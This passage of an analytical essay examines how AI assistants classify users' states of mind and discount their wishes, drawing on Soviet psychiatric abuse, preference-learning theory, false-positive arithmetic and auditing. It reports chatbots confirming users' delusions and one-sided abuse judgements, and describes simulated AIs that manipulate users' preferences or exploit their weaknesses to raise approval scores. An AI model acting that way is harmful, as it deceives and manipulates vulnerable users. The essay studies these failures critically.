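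Opus still had to decide which beliefs were distorted. It was instructed to rely on its best judgment of current scientific or expert consensus, and did not have to research each claim exhaustively. Several of the examples are political, including claims of fraud in the 2020 American election and the beliefs that police in the United States shoot thousands of unarmed people of colour each year and that global warming will soon wipe out humanity. These beliefs belong to opposing political camps, and nothing in the study suggests that Anthropic wanted to silence either camp.

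Expert consensus is a reasonable guide to claims like these because there is a good deal of public evidence about them. It does not help with the engineer who says her managers falsify safety reports, because no expert has an opinion about her factory. Opus would see only what she had typed. It could fairly criticise Claude for telling her it was "100% certain" she was right, because Claude could not know. But a rater that treated her suspicion as a delusion would repeat the mistake of the doctor who never visited the factory.

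### The harm in taking every belief at face value

The same study contains strong evidence that chat assistants should pay attention to users' states of mind. In some of the worst conversations, people suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude told them that technical glitches and coincidences proved they were right, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". People who had begun by asking whether they were crazy later described larger and larger conspiracies. In other conversations, Claude agreed that users were prophets or had cured serious diseases.

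About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In one group of about fifty, people ended relationships, sent hostile messages and prepared public announcements. Some lost money, got into legal trouble or became isolated, and most went on believing what Claude had confirmed. The study also cites a 2025 article by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and others that links long chatbot conversations to delusions and harm.

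A transcript cannot show how such a belief would have developed without the chatbot. Most of the users were looking for confirmation of something they already suspected, and Claude seldom invented the story. Even so, a friend who confirmed a paranoid man's suspicions this way would do him serious harm. If an assistant accepts everything he believes, its agreement can become part of the evidence for his delusion, so it is not neutral about his illness.

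Claude also dismissed some users' objections without any screening system telling it to. In conversations about troubled marriages, it declared spouses abusive after hearing only one side. When users corrected it or said they had mixed feelings, it typically took this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse. Some may have been, since people in abusive marriages often do. But like Grigorenko, they could give no answer that would count against the diagnosis.

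Anthropic lets users rate Claude's responses with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted a distorted belief. Approval was lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Companies train models partly on human preferences, so an assistant could learn from this pattern to flatter people who are becoming deluded.

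The researchers tested this with 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers. A preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and guides training, did not encourage these answers much, but did not discourage them either. The researchers suggest building preference models that explicitly reward empowerment. This would discount some users' approval, because a thumbs up would count for less if the company judged that the user was being misled. That seems right when Claude has convinced a man that he is a prophet, but it is harder to justify when someone knowingly prefers to be told what to do. The researchers acknowledge that the approval may partly reflect a "robust human desire to defer".

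### What the companies promise about autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models' behaviour, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. In October 2025 it added more explicit goals, such as supporting users' relationships with other people and not affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress.

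In January 2026, Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for Claude. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Anthropic's wording is closer to Yudkowsky's than OpenAI's is. OpenAI's rules start from what a user asks for and then limit it for safety, while the constitution also has Claude consider what the user would think after reflection. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, had compared the programmers of coherent extrapolated volition with C. S. Lewis's conditioners. The test works well for the person who wants code, because Claude can ask whether she would like to learn to code, but less well for someone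 who is fond of Claude and says, after thinking about it, that the friendship is good for him. If Claude then replied that he would change his mind on further reflection, Berlin's objection to speaking for a person's real self would apply.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a clearer test. The paper argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It recognises that this could become paternalism, so it distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to hold her to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals or enforces them on her behalf.

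A user consents to guidance when she tells ChatGPT to stop her from chatting after midnight, but not when her conversation is moved to another model because she sounded upset, unless she agreed to this beforehand. Few people would demand consent before ChatGPT tried to prevent a suicide, and Sharma and colleagues also think that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. Emotional attachment is rarely such an emergency, so a company usually has time to ask attached users what they want and has less excuse for deciding without them.

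### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had come to see GPT-4o as a companion, while others preferred it for writing or other work. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Some users who opposed its retirement complained that people dismissed their objection as a sign of dependence.

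Some of OpenAI's reasons for preferring GPT-5 to GPT-4o did not depend on any judgement about the protesters' mental health. The company reported in 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In October, clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because it was harming some users, it acted like the village council that closed a dangerous road. The protesters did not get their way, but they could still dispute the figures behind the decision.

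It would have been different if OpenAI had given users' protest at losing a model less weight because it thought they were addicted. Nothing in its published account of emotional reliance shows that it did. The account gives the example of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which does not describe someone who merely wants to keep a model.

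On Anthropic's scales, distress when the AI is unavailable and worry about losing a conversation count as signs of dependence, and the belief that nobody else understands counts as a sign of attachment. Users are most likely to say these things when a company announces that it is taking a model away. Their protest against the decision could then count as evidence of dependence, which would become a reason to ignore the protest.

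People also get upset when a library closes or a favourite teacher leaves, and nobody takes this as proof of illness. Behaviour from before the announcement would be better evidence of dependence. One user in Anthropic's study asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and others could not get through ordinary decisions without it. Someone like that may need help even if he never signs a petition, and he may also be right that the new model is worse.

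*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a way to weigh the complaint without diagnosing anyone. It treats an AI system as a resource, like money or a library book. A person's freedom consists of everything she could do or be with the resources available to her, given her abilities and her society. An AI system assists her if it helps her advance the plans that matter to her, and the paper counts unjustified paternalism as a failure to assist.

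On this view, the important question about GPT-4o is what its users could do with it that they can no longer do. A novelist could show OpenAI the same scene written with GPT-4o and with its replacement. A shy man who says GPT-4o helped him practise talking to people could say whether he sees his friends more or less than before. OpenAI might still decide that the harm to other users was worse than their loss, but it would have answered their reasons, which it could not do by telling them they were too attached.

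### Powers compared

A classification by ChatGPT can do far less to a person than a Soviet commission could:

| | OpenAI's system | Soviet commission and court |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Suggests a doctor, friend or helpline | Compulsory, including drugs |
| Liberty | Cannot confine anyone | Confinement with no fixed end |
| Requests | Can refuse them or answer only in part | Could take away pencil and paper |
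| Legal effect | None in itself | Person found non-responsible, sometimes tried in his absence |
| Way out | Start again, or use another assistant | Wait for doctors to declare a recovery, often by recanting |

The power to notify other people matters most, because it has effects outside the conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that its human reviewers might report imminent threats of serious violence against others to the police, but that it was not then reporting self-harm. It also introduced alerts for parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's, to be sent if the system detected acute distress. Axios described plans to let adults choose their own trusted contacts. An adult who names a friend in advance has consented to that friend being contacted, but a teenager may not have consented to the alerts, and a false alarm could harm a teenager who is afraid of his parents.

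A chat user is worse off than Grigorenko in one respect. Grigorenko knew that psychiatrists had examined him, whereas a ChatGPT user may notice only that the answers have become more cautious. OpenAI describes no procedure for users to find out how the system has classified a conversation or to contest the classification. A user can tell ChatGPT that it has misunderstood, but the reply comes from the same company's model.

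Outside researchers also have little useful data. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' own questions, and that public collections of conversations may not reflect how most people use AI. It has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's use through a tool that protects users' privacy. Such studies could show that a scale regularly misclassifies novelists as people in crisis, but researchers could not use them to inform a particular novelist that she had been misclassified.

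ChatGPT cannot send anyone to hospital by itself. If a reviewer reported a user to the police, officers might take him to a psychiatrist, who would have to decide whether to detain him. The psychiatrist could correct a mistaken report by examining him afresh, but reading first that an AI had detected signs of psychosis might lead the psychiatrist to find them too.

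## When one system judges everyone's wishes

A psychiatrist who receives a report about a man can talk to him, but a system with hundreds of millions of users has to judge them mostly by what they type, click and buy. To discount only distorted wishes, it must separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even a complete record of people's behaviour is not enough on its own to separate the two.

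### One leafleter, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique in which a program observes people's actions and infers a "reward function", a set of numbers for how much they value each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But the technique usually assumes that people choose well, apart from random slips. This assumption is fairly safe for drivers, who mostly want to reach their destination, but not for someone whose judgment is in dispute.

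Armstrong and Mindermann write the problem as an equation, p(R) = π. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The policy, π, lists what the person would do in every possible situation. An observer sees only π and has to work back to both p and R, which is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

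Suppose that Anton hands out political leaflets in his town's main square. The police have arrested him nine times, and he has gone back after each release. If leafleting is worth 1 to him, staying at home is worth 0, and he is rational, he takes the action with the higher value and goes to the square. If leafleting is instead worth −1 to him, but his mind is so disordered that he always takes the worse action, he still goes. He may also value nothing at all and leaflet out of habit.

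| Explanation | What Anton wants | How he chooses | After a tenth arrest | How to serve his wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To leaflet | Takes the best action | Leaflets | Let him |
| Anti-rational | To stay at home | Takes the worst action | Leaflets | Stop him |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a habit | Leaflets | Makes no difference |

A tenth arrest would not help an observer choose between these explanations. Offering Anton money to stop, or watching him in a country where leafleting is legal, would not help either, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

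The second explanation is absurd when applied to the rest of Anton's life, since he would have to want to starve and keep eating by mistake. But the proof allows any mixture of the two explanations. For every set of wants, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the observer sees. A doctor could therefore say that Anton is rational about food, work and money and disordered only about politics, where he really wants a quiet life. Nothing Anton did could contradict this diagnosis, which is close to how Soviet psychiatrists described dissidents.

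When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reversed explanation is barely longer than the original, because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation from habit is also short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a real person would be longer, because it would have to specify all the person's biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

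The claim that a sensible account would be longer is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and it is open to doubt. A long account could still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, because someone could write the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and include no laws, yet preferring simple laws has served physicists well. But this objection does not apply to the two minus signs, which add almost no complexity by any reasonable measure.

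A related post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that in physics it makes no practical difference which of two theories someone uses if their predictions never differ. It does make a difference with preferences, because we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better, as another post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, explains. An AI trying to help Anton would have to decide whether to let him go to the square.

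### Assumptions that do not come from the evidence

People judge one another's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they did not learn from observation. Anton's friends may assume that a man who keeps suffering for something wants it, while Soviet doctors tended to assume that a sane man would stop. Both assumptions fit the nine arrests, so the friends and the doctors could agree about everything Anton has done and will do and still disagree about whether he is ill.

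Yudkowsky's imagined AI could look inside Fred's mind as well as observe his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using the example of Alice, a poker player who has a strong hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and believe her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his cards are better. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which, but only if he knew what each part of it stood for, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

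A wrong assumption can justify taking a choice away from someone. If an AI tries to maximise a person's reward and assumes he chooses badly, it can usually do better by choosing for him. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such an AI would "take control away from an irrational human". If it assumed that Anton really wanted to stay at home, it would count locking his door as helping him.

Later research has defined the problem more precisely but has not solved it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a perfectly rational person's behaviour does not fully determine their reward function. If each situation carries a bonus that the person gains on arriving and loses on leaving, none of their choices change. Researchers can settle this by fixing the value of one option. In a study of serial fiction readers described by Rawat and Rust, the researchers had to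 assume that giving up the story had a value of zero.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what he wants. An observer who knows only that the person's losses from bad choices become negligible on average can work out his favourite action in each situation, but in general nothing else about his preferences. The observer could tell that Anton likes leafleting best, but not whether Anton would rather stay at home or write to a newspaper if he could no longer leaflet.

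*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the whole approach treats a description of what people do as an instruction for what an AI should do. It also draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be compared on a single scale. If Anton is torn between his leaflets and his children, who miss him when he is in a cell, there may be no single reward function to find.

A designer could also try to avoid guessing what people want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that would increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, which would require no data about any particular person's wishes. It would try to keep Anton free to leaflet or to stay at home. It would also have a reason to protect the manic woman's savings, because it would count her future power as well as her present power. Its designers would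 not have to decide whether Anton is sane, though they would still have to decide which goals to include.

### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

A system that learns to distinguish people's wants from their errors also learns how to exploit the errors. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that chooses one video a day for its user from 1,000. Each video has five features related to what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five features, such as cliffhangers, that exploit the user's weaknesses.

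The user is more likely to watch a video to the end if it matches both his preferences and his weaknesses. If Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and his preferences, and Δ<sub>p</sub> its distance from his weaknesses, he finishes it with probability e<sup>−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²</sup>. But the video's value to him depends only on how well it matches his preferences. That value is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², where zero is the value of doing something else with his time.

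Gorman and Armstrong compared five recommenders and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. Four of them tried to get the user to finish the video, and the fifth chose the video he would like best:

| Recommender | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing at first | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative |
| Knows his preferences | In between | Negative, and worse as it learns his weaknesses |
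| Knows his weaknesses | In between | Negative, but better as it learns his preferences |
| Knows both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Chooses what he would like best | About 46% | About +3 |

The recommender that modeled both did harm because of its goal. It modeled the user's preferences perfectly, as the fifth recommender did. A company that counted only finished videos would have judged it much better than the fifth.

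Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation gives this only limited support, because they built much of the result into it by assuming that weaknesses would affect what the user watched but not what he gained. They also cite an experiment with real users, some of whom clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. A system that tried to maximise clicks would have made their search harder.

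Any system that discounts distorted wishes needs a model of what distorts them. A company might build the model to protect users from their weaknesses, but its advertising department could use the same model to sell them things.

One proposed safeguard is to ask people what they think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish he didn't. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a recommender could warn a user that a video might change his tastes and ask whether he minds. They concede that the recommender could instead try to change what he thinks of his tastes, and then claim his approval.

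Designers also cannot avoid the question by relying on what people would want after calm reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that calm reflection is itself a standard, which a person may not accept. Some people think they are most themselves when they are moved or angry.

### Twelve million false alarms

Even a system with sensible assumptions and a low error rate would make many mistakes if it judged everyone. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a system has 1.2 billion users and 0.1 per cent of them have a disorder that distorts their wishes. The system correctly flags 95 per cent of these people and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

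| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 1,140,000 | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Sound | 11,988,000 | 1,186,812,000 | 1,198,800,000 |
| Total | 13,128,000 | 1,186,872,000 | 1,200,000,000 |

Only about 9 per cent of the people the system flags have distorted wishes. The other 12 million are false positives, yet the company could truthfully say that the system is right about 99 per cent of users. Both figures can be true because the base rate is low, meaning that few users have distorted wishes. A doctor who used the same test on 1,000 patients, half of them ill, would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag five, so 99 per cent of those he flagged would be ill. His flags would be more reliable because most of his patients came to him when something seemed wrong, while the system tests everyone who logs in.

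If 0.1 per cent of users were of unsound mind, the system would have to clear about 99.9 per cent of the others for even half of its flags to be right. That base rate is plausible, since OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users.

False positives are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose a million of the sound users are persistent complainants like the engineer with her safety reports, and the system wrongly flags 60 per cent of them. These 600,000 mistakes add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate, so the system could be wrong about most dissenters and still be very accurate on average.

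How much this matters depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If it shows them a helpline number, most of the 12 million will ignore it. If it gives their wishes less weight when it helps to set rules for everyone, they lose some say over their own lives for no good reason.

### Three opinions from one model

Doctors often order a second test to catch false positives. If a second system were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would wrongly flag only about 120,000 of the 12 million. About 90 per cent of the people flagged by both systems would have distorted wishes. But if the second system were a copy of the first, it could flag all 12 million again.

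If three human examiners each wrongly find 5 per cent of healthy people ill, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.0125 per cent of healthy people (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or 125 in a million. Three copies of one AI model with the same error rate could all be wrong about the same 5 per cent, or 50,000 in a million. The copies might sometimes disagree, because chat models' output is partly random, but they would tend to flag the same people for the same reasons.

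Human examiners are seldom fully independent. In Moscow, where one school had trained most of the psychiatrists, they could repeat one another's mistakes. Even so, the first commission to examine Grigorenko, in Tashkent in 1969, found him sane. If one AI model had been used for every commission in the Soviet Union, a second hearing in another city would probably have helped him much less.

Researchers call reliance on the same or similar systems algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers who can rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or with their own judgment. It shows that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one of them. Each employer has good reason to choose the more accurate tool, but when they all do, they lose the benefit of making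 different mistakes.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a serious moral wrong, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, its quirks can shut one person out of a range of jobs. Similarly, a petitioner whom one AI assistant treats as deluded can switch to another company's assistant, but this won't help if it runs on the same model.

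How often this happens depends on what the systems share. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably gave more of their bad outcomes to the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model, so sharing a component does not always have this effect.

Different companies' models can make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models were answering test questions rather than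 judging people's minds, but the results are a reason not to count two companies' models as two independent opinions.

### Complaints that stop counting

A company usually learns about its system's mistakes from complaints. If the system discounts the wishes of people it flags, it also gives less weight to complaints from those it has wrongly flagged.

Suppose a tenth of the 12 million wrongly flagged users complain about how the assistant treats them. The company counts each of these 1.2 million complaints as a tenth of an ordinary one because they come from flagged users, so they add up to 120,000. In the same month, a fault in the payment page draws complaints from 200,000 users whom the system has cleared. The company fixes the payment page first, although six times as many people complained about the assistant. This can happen without anyone at the company being hostile to the flagged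 users or knowing that most of them are sound.

The mistake can also pass into the next version of the system. If the company trains a new model on past flags, the model learns to flag people who write like the engineer as deluded. When both versions flag her, the company may take this as confirmation that the first was right.

In time, people may stop complaining because they have learned that it does no good, or because the system has changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. An AI is scored on how Bob feels at each moment. It loses 100 points the first time it influences him, but gains 100 each time after that because he now approves. Over three or more steps, its best policy is always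 to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then say in any survey that he was satisfied.

The same reasoning applies to a user who gives up a sound complaint. If the assistant is scored on how content he is, its score rises when he stops caring about bribery in his town, and his silence looks like evidence that it was right to discount him. Ashton and Franklin note that it becomes hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave as it predicts.

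Relying on people's original wishes instead would not solve this. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that follows what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If he began with unhealthy ways of thinking, it might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have started to question them. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes an AI should follow, and all eight had flaws. Some encouraged influence that people would not want, and others were so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

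### Testing the examiner

Outsiders can test software easily and in secret, which gives it one great advantage over a psychiatric commission. The American examinations of 1989 took more than a year to negotiate and were not blind. An auditor could send an AI system thousands of made-up or anonymised conversations overnight, from a mix of sound and deluded users, and the people scoring its answers would not need to know which users were which.

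Auditors could also change one detail at a time, for example by sending the same letter of complaint about a mayor from the ruling party and about one from the opposition. If the system flagged only one letter, it would be responding to politics rather than signs of illness. This test would not have worked on Snezhnevsky, because he would have remembered the first letter when he read the second.

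Such an audit needs cases where the right answer is known from a source other than the system or one like it. In the engineer's case, auditors could take old complaints that inspectors later confirmed and check how many the system would have treated as delusions. They should not leave the scoring to another language model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

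The audit also needs to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than one sound user in a thousand, auditors would have to test about 3,000 sound users without a false positive. A limit of one in ten thousand would require about 30,000. They would have to repeat the test for petitioners, religious minorities and any other group likely to attract suspicion, because an average over all users could conceal the 600,000 complainants.

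Auditors cannot learn from made-up conversations how many real users the system has misjudged. The company would have to let them draw a random sample of flagged users and invite those users to see a clinician who did not know what the system had decided. In the invented example, only about 87 of every 1,000 flagged users would have distorted wishes, so even a small sample would show that most flags were wrong, if enough of those invited took part. The auditors would also need access to the version that people actually use. Otherwise the company could replace its system just before an inspection, much as Soviet officials released patients whom the Americans had asked to see.

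If the auditors found a fault, the company could correct it for every user at once. Soviet psychiatrists had to reverse diagnoses one patient at a time, and reached Grigorenko's only after his death. But a new version of the software would not by itself restore what people had lost under the old one. The company would need a record of whom it had flagged and which decisions had relied on the flag, and it would have to tell those people. It would also have to test the new version before release, because an update can spread a new mistake to every user just as quickly.

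Audits work best for beliefs, since somebody can check whether a factory's safety reports are false. Wishes are harder to audit, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Two honest teams of auditors could study Anton's complete record and disagree about whether the system was wrong to discount his wish to leaflet, because one team assumed that a man wants what he keeps risking arrest for and the other assumed that a healthy man would have stopped. Further testing would not settle the disagreement. The company would have to publish the assumption its system uses so that Anton could at least argue with it.
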